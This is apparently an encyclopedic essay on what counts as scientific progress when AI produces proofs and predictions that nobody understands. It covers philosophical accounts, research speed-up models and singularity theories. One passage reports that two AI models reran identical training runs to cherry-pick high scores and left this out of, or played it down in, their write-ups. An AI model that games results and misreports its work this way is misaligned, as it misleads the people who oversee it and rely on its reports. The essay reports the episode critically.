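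Dellsén prefers an account based on understanding. In *Scientific Progress: Knowledge versus Understanding* (2016), he proposes that science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world than before. He later revised this in *The Noetic Approach* to say that progress occurs when new public information enables the relevant people, including doctors and engineers, to understand something better. A discovery that a company keeps secret therefore doesn't count as progress.

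Larry Laudan, building on the work of Thomas Kuhn, proposed in 1977 that a field progresses when it leaves fewer or less important problems unsolved. The field's own assumptions determine what counts as a problem and what counts as a solution, and a solution doesn't have to be true. On this account, medieval doctors made progress when they explained why bloodletting cures most diseases, even though it doesn't. Laudan accepted this because he wanted progress to be something people can recognize, and he thought they could never be sure which theories were true.

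Karl Popper suggested that theories progress by getting closer to the truth, and Ilkka Niiniluoto developed the idea in detail. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. The theory that it is cold, rainy and windy is wrong about one thing, while the theory that it is cold, dry and still is wrong about three, so the first is closer to the truth.

David Miller objected that such rankings depend on vocabulary. Someone could describe the same weather by saying whether it is hot, whether heat and rain match (both present or both absent), and whether heat and wind match. The actual weather is hot, and both pairs match. In these terms, the "cold, rainy and windy" theory gets all three wrong, while the "cold, dry and still" theory gets only one wrong. Niiniluoto's account therefore needs a reason to prefer one vocabulary over another.

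### A proof and a predictor

The accounts differ on whether scientific progress includes a machine-checked proof that nobody understands, such as the Riemann proof, or an accurate predictor that nobody can explain, such as AlphaFold.

| Account | Proof nobody understands | Predictor nobody can explain |
|---|---|---|
| More knowledge (Bird) | Progress, because people now know that the theorem is true | Progress, if its record is good enough evidence for its predictions |
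| More understanding (Dellsén) | Little progress until people can learn from it | Some progress, because prediction is part of understanding |
| More problems solved (Laudan) | Progress, if mathematicians accept it as a solution | Progress on predicting shapes, but not on explaining them |
| Closer to the truth (Niiniluoto) | Depends on how the account treats theorems | Progress, if its predictions replace less accurate ones |

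Theorems are a problem for Niiniluoto's account, which measures progress by closeness to the truth, because they follow from axioms that mathematicians already accept. Dellsén points out that adding a logical consequence to a set of theories doesn't bring the set closer to the truth, since the theories already implied it. By that reasoning, no theorem would count as progress. Niiniluoto's supporters could avoid this conclusion by considering only the statements that mathematicians have explicitly accepted. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would then count as progress, whether or not anyone understood the proof.

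Laudan's account can't settle the question either, because mathematicians disagree about what a solution has to provide. If they decided that a proof assistant's certificate was enough, Laudan could count even that change of standards as progress.

Dellsén's verdicts are the most surprising, because on his account the opaque predictor counts as more progress than the opaque proof. He argues that someone who can predict the weather from a range of barometer readings partly understands it, even without an explanation. But that person has learned a rule, such as that falling pressure often means a storm, whereas a biologist who looks up AlphaFold's predictions one at a time may know only that the program is usually right. On Dellsén's later definition, people understand something to the extent that they have an accurate and comprehensive model of what depends on what, and the biologist's model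 of proteins may have barely improved.

Dellsén's revised account is harder to apply to the Riemann proof. The proof's code is public, so perhaps it already enables mathematicians to understand more. But Dellsén also distinguishes between making progress and promoting it, and thinks that until someone interprets raw data, it only promotes progress. The proof's seventeen million lines of uncommented code seem closer to raw data than to an explanation.

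### Objections to Bird and Dellsén

Births outside Berlin's hospitals have risen and fallen with the number of storks around the city. People can know this, so Bird's account seems to require calling it progress. Dellsén thinks that would be a mistake because the correlation explains nothing.

Bird replies that even modest additions to knowledge can be progress. In a lecture summarized in PhilEvents' *Scientific progress as the accumulation of scientific knowledge* (2022), he gave the example of learning that X-rays exist. Wilhelm Röntgen called them X-rays in 1895 because he did not know what they were. Dellsén could say that Röntgen promoted progress, and he allows that such a contribution may be worth more in the end than a small gain in understanding. Still, it seems odd to deny that physics had advanced before anyone explained the rays. The Riemann hypothesis is more like Röntgen's discovery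 than like the storks, because so much other mathematics depends on it.

Critics also question whether progress requires good evidence. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, based on unreliable observations. N-rays do not exist, but Bird argues that even if they did, Blondlot's lucky guess would not have been progress. Rowbottom (2010) argues in *What scientific progress is not* that a belief can count as progress without good evidence. Dellsén suggests that people hesitate to call Blondlot's guess progress because they disapprove of his methods.

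Dellsén's own example is Albert Einstein's 1905 explanation of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Dellsén considers it progress even though Einstein proposed it before the evidence was in and relied on a theory of heat that was still speculative. The Riemann hypothesis is the reverse case, because number theorists now have overwhelming evidence for it but no explanation.

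A possible objection to Dellsén's account is that it implies a novelist who happened to invent a correct explanation would have advanced science. His revised account avoids this by counting only information that comes from scientific research. Experimenters may also feel slighted if collecting data only promotes progress, rather than counting as progress itself. Dellsén replies that they can still contribute more than the theorists who use the data, and that some data is collected so haphazardly that nobody can learn anything from it.

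### What a proof is for

De Toffoli and Duede argued in December 2026 that the machine-generated Riemann proof lacks what mathematicians want from a proof. They say a proof is valuable because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since a mathematician can in principle check the argument independently. For this, a proof has to be intelligible, and mathematicians have to be able to share and discuss its ideas. A computer can check a formal proof that has neither quality. Many mathematicians regard formal proofs as the ideal, but De Toffoli and Duede think the influx of AI-written ones may lead them to choose a different ideal.

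The topologist William Thurston made a related argument in his 1994 paper *On proof and progress in mathematics*. He thought the important question was how mathematicians advance human understanding, and that proving theorems was only part of the answer. In his view, few people seriously doubted the four-colour theorem, but they objected to its computer proof because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true. He compared this to printing out the first 10,000 primes and then realizing that the list was not what one wanted.

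Thurston's best evidence came from his own work on foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. As a young man he proved dramatic theorems in quick succession, and within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it. Thurston thought plenty of interesting questions remained. He blamed the departures on his papers, which few people could follow, and on a system that gave credit mainly for new theorems. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he sent out notes explaining how he thought, and the mailing list grew to about 1,200 people. This is only one mathematician's account of one field, but it suggests that a rapid supply of correct theorems can drive people away from a subject.

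*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) warns that people often quote Thurston without the context. He was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticized him for never fully publishing the proof of a major result. Thurston understood his theorem but hadn't written down all the details, whereas Alpöge published a complete proof that he did not fully understand. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that Thurston was so gifted that he should be careful about assuming others had the same needs. Thurston also called the effort to formalize mathematics very worthwhile and expected computers to help with it.

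One reply to De Toffoli and Duede is that they have redefined the word "proof". Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago. Under that definition, a proof is a list of formal statements, each of which must be an axiom or follow from two earlier ones by the rule that A and "if A then B" give B. The definition does not require a reader. But it is fairly recent, and for most of history a proof was something a person could follow. Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, also deny that formal correctness is either necessary or sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value.

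It matters little whether Alpöge's code is called a certificate, because mathematicians have an excellent reason to believe the theorem either way. Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. That is true of someone who reads about the check, but someone who runs it relies on software and hardware instead of another person's word. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems from other fields whose proofs they have never read. These points weaken De Toffoli and Duede's argument about trust. Their argument about intelligibility is stronger, because a certificate does not give mathematicians ideas they can use elsewhere.

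### Using the theorem without the proof

Later work can rely on the Riemann hypothesis even if nobody ever understands the proof. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a test for prime numbers that depends on the generalized hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds, every odd composite number n fails the test for at least one trial value no larger than

2 × (ln n)²

For a 100-digit number, the limit is about 106,000, so a number that passes every trial up to that limit must be prime. A programmer can now rely on this without knowing anything about the proof. Other ways to prove that a number is prime already existed, but many published theorems also assume the hypothesis, and those that need only the part now proved no longer have to assume it.

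In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) called OpenAI's October manuscripts a "sterile repository of dead logical artifacts". They argued that people come to believe a theorem only after they have read, criticized and absorbed it. Two days after the date on their paper, Alpöge released his code, and within another day the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib had declared full confidence in a proof that nobody had read. DeMillo and Lipton were wrong about belief, at least in this case, and a theorem that other people can use is hardly sterile. They may still be right that nobody has absorbed its ideas.

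How much a missing explanation matters depends on the theorem. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a machine that produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have gained much less from that proof than they did from Andrew Wiles's. Few other results depend on the theorem, but the methods Wiles developed to prove it helped others settle further questions about elliptic curves.

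*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) says the Riemann proof has an "understanding debt" because no one yet understands why its long chain of theta lifts works. The paper argues that until someone does, the idea can't be applied to the next problem. That is true of human mathematicians, but Claude might be able to reuse the method by itself. Three days after the proof was certified, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed an open collaboration whose goals include a version that people can read.

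### Three reasons to want understanding

Heidari and Mohseni argue that one indispensable aim of science is for people to understand the world together and pass that understanding on. They give three reasons.

1. Understanding is an achievement that is valuable in itself, beyond the knowledge it brings.
2. It is useful, because people who understand something can anticipate and correct failures, including failures of the AI systems they rely on.
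3. It lets a society govern itself, because people can't contest or correct decisions that depend on things they don't understand.

The reasons don't apply equally to every result. Lean's kernel can catch errors in a proof without human help, so the practical reason is weak for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the main reason left is the value of understanding in itself. The practical and political reasons are much stronger for an opaque model that sets hospital priorities, and even someone who doesn't value understanding for its own sake should accept them.

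On this view, a verified finding is only potential progress until people in the field understand it. Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for handling findings that are verified but not yet understood. Two are the labeling rules described earlier, for AI results and for papers that rely on unexplained ones. They also want funders to pay for explaining such results and institutions to give credit for it, starting with the riskiest results and those that affect decisions about what society should pursue.

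Researchers who rely on Miller's test in a paper would therefore state that their result depends on a theorem nobody can yet explain. It is less clear how urgently the Riemann proof needs explaining, because much depends on it but it is very unlikely to be wrong. The money might be better spent on explaining how a drug works, even if less science depends on the answer.

Heidari and Mohseni favour labelling results as explained or unexplained over rules about how researchers may use AI, because false labels are easier to catch than broken rules. A reviewer can ask an author to explain a result, but nobody can see whether a researcher consulted an AI system in private. A yes-or-no label doesn't show how much of a result people can explain. Several mathematicians can explain the whole disproof of the unit distance conjecture, while others can explain only the final steps of the Riemann proof.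 Someone will also have to update the labels as people work out explanations.

### The cost in lives

If a disease kills 100,000 people a year, and research takes two years longer when people have to understand every step, insisting on understanding could lead to 200,000 more deaths. A critic might accept that individuals can do science for the pleasure of understanding things, but deny that the public should fund slower research.

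Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors use a treatment before anyone could explain it. But they add that when people use something nobody understands, they become less able to foresee and correct the consequences. In the extreme case, human survival could depend on being able to repair or replace the systems people rely on.

Heidari and Mohseni also accept that research itself may sometimes have to skip understanding, and would allow this on four conditions. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must decide democratically, the decision must be public, and the results must get priority for later explanation. Humans would still choose the goals. Heidari and Mohseni admit that some cost remains, since money spent explaining a treatment that already works cannot be spent on finding new ones.

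Letting doctors use unexplained treatments removes much of the objection, but it does nothing about delays in finding treatments. The exception for urgent research is meant to address those delays, but Heidari and Mohseni don't say how high the stakes must be for it to apply. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so a large part of medical research might qualify. If it did, their principle would mainly restrict research where speed matters less.

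### AI systems as members of the community

If AI systems can explain and criticize scientific results, perhaps they should count as members of the scientific community. The community would then understand whatever these systems understood, which might already include the Riemann proof.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that even if AI systems were members, their understanding would not be human understanding. People can't decide what to do, or challenge a decision, using an explanation that exists only inside a machine. They add that current AI systems don't answer to professional norms and have no reputation to lose, although people can hold their developers to account. But communities have changed their membership rules before, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that future systems might qualify.

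In that case, they say, the wider community would have to decide how much influence to give AI systems over the direction of research. If people could also confirm independently that the systems were reliable and shared human aims, the practical reason for human understanding would weaken, but the other two reasons would remain.

Part of this reply is true by definition, and it will not persuade someone who thinks science aims at understanding wherever it occurs. The point about self-government is stronger. A patient who wants to refuse a treatment, or a voter who opposes a policy, needs reasons they can understand and question. An AI system could meet that need by teaching people its explanation, whether or not it counted as a member of the community.

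### Credit, funding and textbooks

Dellsén points out that an account of progress gives scientists reasons to choose some projects over others. Suppose a funder can pay for either a thousand new machine-checked theorems or a clear explanation of one important theorem. Bird's account seems to favour the theorems, while Dellsén's seems to favour the explanation. But even a funder who agreed with Bird might pay for the explanation, because AI companies already produce new theorems at their own expense. Heidari and Mohseni want funders to ask applicants how they will keep understanding their own work.

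Mathematicians now give most of the credit to whoever proves a theorem. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* notes that a guide to someone else's proof is not a theorem, so someone who spent three years writing a readable version of the Riemann proof might get little credit. Thurston compared mathematics to soccer, where people don't judge players only by the goals they score. Heidari and Mohseni propose that universities judge researchers on a few works each researcher chooses, consider how clear those works are, and give more credit for textbooks, reviews and training students.

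Journals will have to decide what a paper should add to a machine-checked proof. Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, suggests that authors state why they chose the problem, set out the reasoning that led to the result, break the proof into parts, and list the axioms each part depends on. Readers could then see where the theorem might be strengthened and which parts might work in other theories.

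Textbooks can include a theorem before anyone can teach its proof. Books on graph theory usually state the four-colour theorem without proving it, and prove the easier theorem that five colours are enough for any map. If the Riemann hypothesis were proved in a way nobody could follow, a number theory textbook could likewise present it as a theorem, teach its consequences and note that nobody had yet written a readable proof. Medical textbooks have long described lithium as a treatment for bipolar disorder while noting that how it works is not fully understood.

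## How far human understanding limits the pace of research

Researchers can use the Riemann hypothesis without waiting for someone to explain its proof. In other projects, a researcher has to understand one result before choosing the next experiment, so even very fast machines have to wait. How much human understanding limits the pace of research depends on how often this happens.

### A model with two speeds

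Suppose that steps which need human understanding take up a share s of the time in a research project, and that people still do them at the old speed. Machines do everything else k times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If 20 days of a 100-day project need human understanding (s = 0.2), machines that are 100 times faster would shrink the other 80 days to 0.8 of a day. The project would take 20.8 days, making it about 4.8 times as fast. If only two days need human understanding (s = 0.02), the project would take just under three days, making it about 34 times as fast. Machines ten times faster still would raise the speedup in the first case only from 4.8 to 4.98, and no machine could raise it above 5. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured s for a whole science.

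Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats it as one case of a broader economic model. In one example, a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines, which then become infinitely productive. Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.5, because two thirds of the work remains. Jones gets 2.25, which is 1.5 × 1.5, because the laboratory can also move the money it spent on machines to the remaining work. Moving the money helps only if more people can share that work, as technicians can when twice as many of them run twice as many experiments. Doubling the number of mathematicians may not halve the time it takes to understand a proof.

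Jones also gives a reason to take such limits seriously. His computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists have not come to understand the economy thousands of times faster, because other steps limited their progress.

Once machines have sped up the other steps, the human steps take nearly all the time, 20 of the 20.8 days in the first example. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that AI agents in OpenAI's research organization put in 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour. It adds that hard-to-automate tasks could hold back progress as they fill more of the researchers' time.

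Estimating s would require a list of research tasks, the time each takes and which of them have to wait for others. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* begins such a list, with more than sixty tasks in AI research. Each has a score from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, but the scores are the research group's own judgements.

### When results pile up

The formula assumes that machines stop while people think. Suppose instead that machines keep going and, to use illustrative numbers again, produce 1,000 results a year while people understand 200. The backlog would grow by 800 a year and reach 8,000 after ten years. People would then need another 40 years to clear it, even if the machines stopped.

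This backlog slows research only if later work depends on people understanding the results in it. Machines can go on producing 1,000 results a year if they can build on ones that nobody has understood. If people have to understand each result before anyone can build on it, output falls to 200 a year. If only some results need human understanding before work can continue, perhaps 150 of the 1,000, people could keep up, provided they could tell which ones those were.

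Terence Tao expects mathematicians to face several backlogs of this kind. Researchers in the experimental sciences already report a different one, of ideas waiting to be tested. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a survey of 637 American and British researchers by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. The researchers said AI saved them about seven hours a week, and nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. In a 40-hour week, seven spare hours would let someone do about a fifth more of the same work. But many hypotheses need laboratory time, and Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, which covers the same study, reports that AI is helping less there.

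### Choosing questions

People may have to understand a step because AI still does it badly or because they are unwilling to hand over the decision. Better AI would reduce the need for human understanding in the first case, but not necessarily in the second. Most of the tests so far concern AI research, partly because an intelligence explosion would depend on automating it. They may therefore be a poor guide to biology or physics.

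*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results when given a problem. The model under test only described experiments. A separate model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code, so that coding skill would not decide the outcome. The eight tasks included choosing training data for a language model, and each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard.

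The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. A run cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

Designing experiments for a given problem may therefore no longer need a person, at least when each attempt gets a quick and reliable score. Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method in four of the tasks. The two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The experts never attempted this harder version and might also have done worse on it.

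Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents research questions with no score to optimize. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that its data had changed. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and access to the internet and AI chips. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers.

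The agents did all the engineering without help, although nine of the eleven colleagues Kirgis et al. had asked for predictions expected them to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The agents started from hypotheses much like the authors' own early ideas, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither spent even half of its money. The authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. Kirgis et al. repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same ways.

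The agents in the main runs used Opus 4.8, which Jaffe and Sherburn found to be about 84% as efficient as the best experts. The model came close to experts when it had a score to improve, but did badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had already chosen their own approach to the question and knew that AI had written the papers. Stronger models have since appeared.

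Measuring how well a model chooses research questions is hard because experts disagree about which ones are good. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Although Anthropic looked for pairs on which researchers agreed, it estimates that a researcher would agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

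*Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev et al., 2026) describes posing the right questions as the main skill that AI lacks in physics. It lists new solutions and new equations that AI has discovered, but has only a question mark for new mathematical frameworks, a category in which its human examples include calculus. Mathematicians also posed the famous problems that AI solved in 2026, such as the Riemann hypothesis.

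### Noticing errors

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method, SDPO, has a language model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never seen SDPO, each got 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

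Sol's method achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain after Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training, and Fable's made no real improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs many times and kept the best scores, which inflates the results. For example, if a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the best of ten runs will typically score about 53. Fable wrote in its notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up at all.

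Owen and Bye therefore had to check every result themselves. Research that machines do quickly can create slow work for people, which raises s. Two newer models scored better, probably because their training data included SDPO, but they did not fully match it either.

Jaffe and Sherburn saw a milder form of the same weakness in Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. The best human experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Such repeats would be easy to require automatically, so this error does not show that a person has to understand the research.

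In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts. One AI reviewer called the personas agent's choice of traits the "friendliest possible case" for its method, and the human expert also objected that the traits looked hand-picked. The agents needed to start again, but they mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. Apparently a human was still needed to act sensibly on the faults. Whether the AI reviewers could reliably spot faults is also uncertain, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

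### Carrying an idea to another field

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model search the literature and classify 540 of the models' submissions by novelty. It found no components that were new to the literature. The more efficient runs mostly combined known techniques. The experts also mostly combined known components, in 72% of their submissions. Another 20% followed an existing recipe, and 8% substantially changed a known component. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough for anyone to invent much.

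The strongest submissions also did not borrow from other fields in surprising ways. AI has already borrowed in this way in mathematics, for example when it used tools from number theory to disprove the unit distance conjecture in geometry.

As humanity learns more, each person can master only a shrinking share of what is known, so researchers specialize more narrowly and need more colleagues to cover a subject. Jones calls this the "burden of knowledge". Researchers may also need longer to reach the frontier. One Useful Thing's *And the great gears begin to turn* reports that half of all pioneering contributions in science now come after age 40, whereas breakthroughs used to come from younger scientists. AI may have an advantage because it can draw on many fields at once, and Jones thinks this could help it overcome the limits of human creativity.

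Writing an explanation can also save researchers more time than it takes. Suppose that 100 researchers each need 30 days to learn how a difficult proof works, or 3,000 days in all. If someone spends 300 days writing an account that lets each of them learn it in ten, the total falls to 1,300 days. The account saves no time, however, if AI systems do all the later work and have no use for it.

### Deciding on use

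Regulators can approve a drug without knowing how it works, but they have to understand the evidence that it is safe and effective, and someone has to decide whether its benefits justify its risks. AI could summarize the evidence in minutes, but most people would probably still want a human to be responsible for the decision.

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects this kind of work to remain even if AI can do every task that people know how to specify. People would handle the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalize. He calls the resulting human bottleneck a good thing, because people can stay in control without taking part in every task, as long as they can oversee the whole process at enough points. He cites software companies that now have AI write nearly all their code but, in his view, release software only moderately faster, with unclear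 benefits for users. This is an informal observation, and companies may still be learning how to use the tools.

Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, says that in some settings the scientist's role can already shrink to little more than setting the goal, prompting the system and supervising it. He and Narayanan agree that people supervise, so the pace of research depends heavily on how long supervision takes. Cosme Llópez (2026), in *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents*, says that if a person has to approve every result in a group of mathematicians, people become the bottleneck, but if nobody approves any, the group can't trust its own work.

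### Would research go faster without explanations?

Shalyt and colleagues consider the possibility that AI systems will develop new kinds of mathematics that they can communicate to one another but not explain to people. They write that attempts at human understanding "might just slow down progress". This has some support from what AI researchers call the "bitter lesson", that methods relying on huge amounts of computing and data have often beaten methods built on human theories. ECMWF's learned weather model is a partial example, as it often beats a system based on equations.

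Shalyt and colleagues reply that the lesson applies best where data is plentiful. Some of the deepest advances in physics began when physicists had little data or had misinterpreted it, and they used new principles to decide what to measure. A predictor with no explicit theory also gives researchers no particular assumption to test and reject, so they can only retrain it. If machines made a discovery in terms no human could follow, people might not notice that anything important had happened.

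Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, argue that AI could make science slower overall. They start from what they call the production–progress paradox, in which individual researchers produce more and more while science as a whole, by most measures, advances more slowly. They partly blame universities and funders for rewarding the number of papers. AI makes papers much easier to write without necessarily making breakthroughs easier. It also lets people use methods they don't understand, and their earlier review of research using machine learning found errors that affected more than 600 papers.

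Extra output can slow science in absolute terms only if it does some harm, which it can do by using up people's attention. Suppose that a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, of which 100 are valuable, and that a scientist has time to read 100. Reading at random, they find about ten valuable ones. If AI raises the total to 3,000 but the number of valuable papers only to 120, the same scientist finds about four, even though the field has produced more good work. A good filter would reverse this result.

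Scientists used to filter papers partly by the quality of the writing. Bresnahan (2026), in *LLMs and the work of science*, summarizes an essay by Anna Wexler, who says journals now receive manuscripts whose fluent prose can conceal weak reasoning. Finding these flaws takes time, editors pass the job to overwhelmed reviewers, and some reviewers use AI. Bresnahan shares the concern but thinks counting papers was a poor way to judge scientists long before AI.

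The evidence that science was already slowing is fairly good, at least by economic measures. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, notes that US productivity has grown more slowly than it did in the 1950s and 1960s, although the country has many more researchers. Many economists think discoveries have become harder to make, with the burden of knowledge as one possible reason, while the White House science office appears to blame funding agencies and universities. Neither explanation requires research output to have grown faster than understanding, so the slowdown only indirectly supports Kapoor and Narayanan. Narayanan himself points out that people can recognize true progress only in retrospect, which makes a claim about AI's effect hard to test for now.

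### Whether AI narrows the range of topics

If scientists all consult similar AI models, they may end up studying similar things. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Qianyue Hao, James Evans and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers had used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders more than a year earlier. But papers that used AI covered a range of topics about 4.6% narrower than other papers did, and scientists who built on the same AI paper engaged with one another's work 22% less.

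Hao and colleagues used another AI model to map papers by subject, with similar papers close together, and measured how much of the map each group covered. A different map might give a different figure, and 4.6% is a small effect. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* also stresses that the career benefits are associations and may not be caused by AI. The result on topics may not be caused by AI either, because AI methods work best where there is plenty of data, and scientists in popular, data-rich areas may have adopted them first. Comparing AI papers with other papers also doesn't show whether science as a whole now covers a narrower range of topics than it would have without AI.

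Most of those papers also appeared before scientists began using chatbots, and some evidence on chatbots points in the other direction. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* cites a second large study, by Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), of scientists who appeared to have started writing with language models. Their output rose by 24% to 89%, depending on the field and the author's background, and they cited a more varied set of earlier work, including more books and more recent papers. But among papers written with AI, complex writing was no longer a sign of a good paper, which fits Wexler's complaint.

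Scientists can cite more widely and still ask a narrower set of questions, so both studies could be right. Neither measures whether anyone understood the papers. But if AI does narrow the range of questions, more human judgement in choosing them could make research more productive, even though it would take longer.

### Mathematics and the laboratory

Human understanding limits the pace of research most when nothing else is slow. The table compares two imaginary ten-year projects. In each, one year of the work requires human understanding, and AI does its share of the work 100 times faster.

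| | Mathematics | Drug development |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments, trials and regulators | 0 years | 6 years |
| Steps that need human understanding | 1 year | 1 year |
| Everything else | 9 years | 3 years |
| Total with AI | 1.09 years | 7.03 years |
| Total with AI if no step needs human understanding | 0.10 years | 6.04 years |

Without the need for human understanding, the mathematics project would finish about eleven times faster, but the drug would arrive only a year earlier. Jones similarly expects that a superintelligent machine could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but might speed it up only modestly in drug development or particle physics. In his model, infinitely capable machines could make progress up to 225 times as fast if they did 90% of what human researchers now do, but at most four times as fast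 if they did only 25%.

Mathematicians are already close to the first column. Cosme Llópez reports that the share of new mathematics preprints disclosing a substantial contribution from AI rose from 1.4% in March 2026 to 14.1% by 20 August, though some of the rise may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose it. In one of Tao's projects, he had expected formalization tasks to wait weeks for a volunteer, but agents now finish them in hours. Lean can check the proofs, so people mainly need to read the statements. If mathematicians wanted only more theorems, s could become very small. But many also want to understand the theorems, so their reading speed limits how fast they get what they want.

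Clinical trials are slow whether or not anyone understands the drug, because patients have to take it long enough for its effects to show. Understanding the drug could still shorten some trials. Suppose a drug helps a third of patients and does nothing for the rest. The average benefit across all patients is then a third of the benefit to those who respond. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the average benefit, so a trial of responders alone would need roughly a ninth as many. To run that trial, doctors would have to predict who would respond, which they still can't do reliably for lithium.

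## Loss of human understanding as a threshold in accounts of the singularity

If machines did nearly all the research in a field, its results might come faster than anyone could understand them. Some writers call a point like this the singularity. Others use the word for the point at which machines start to improve themselves or ordinary life changes completely. Either could happen while people still understood the technology around them.

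### What fails in each account

In mathematics and physics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or the usual equations stop working. Ulam applied the word to human history in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his 1958 memoir of von Neumann. He recalled a conversation between them about how technology and ways of living kept changing faster. The trend seemed to lead to a singularity beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". This singularity would end a way of life, but people might understand the way of life that followed perfectly well.

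Many later accounts use a mechanism that the British statistician Good proposed in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that it would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that many quotations leave out.

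Good also thought people would have to understand more about the brain, or about human thought, before they could build the machine. AI developers have since made a lot of progress without that understanding. Gamburd quotes an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist that describes AI as "grown more than designed".

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the loss of human understanding central to his account of the singularity. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) quotes his 1983 prediction that after people create intelligences greater than their own, "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point where "our old models must be discarded", after a runaway "beyond any hope of control". Vinge reported that science-fiction writers had already run into "an opaque wall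 across the future". He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge thought a singularity required superhuman intelligence. Without it, he thought, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". That is a fair description of mathematics in late 2026, which has a backlog of proofs that nobody has explained, but Vinge would not have called this backlog a singularity.

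The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He extends exponential trends, such as the growth of computing power, into the future, and LessWrong gives his date for the singularity as 2045. He expects change to become so fast by then that people can't keep up unless they merge with their machines. He attributes this limit to the speed of the unaided brain and thinks technology will overcome it.

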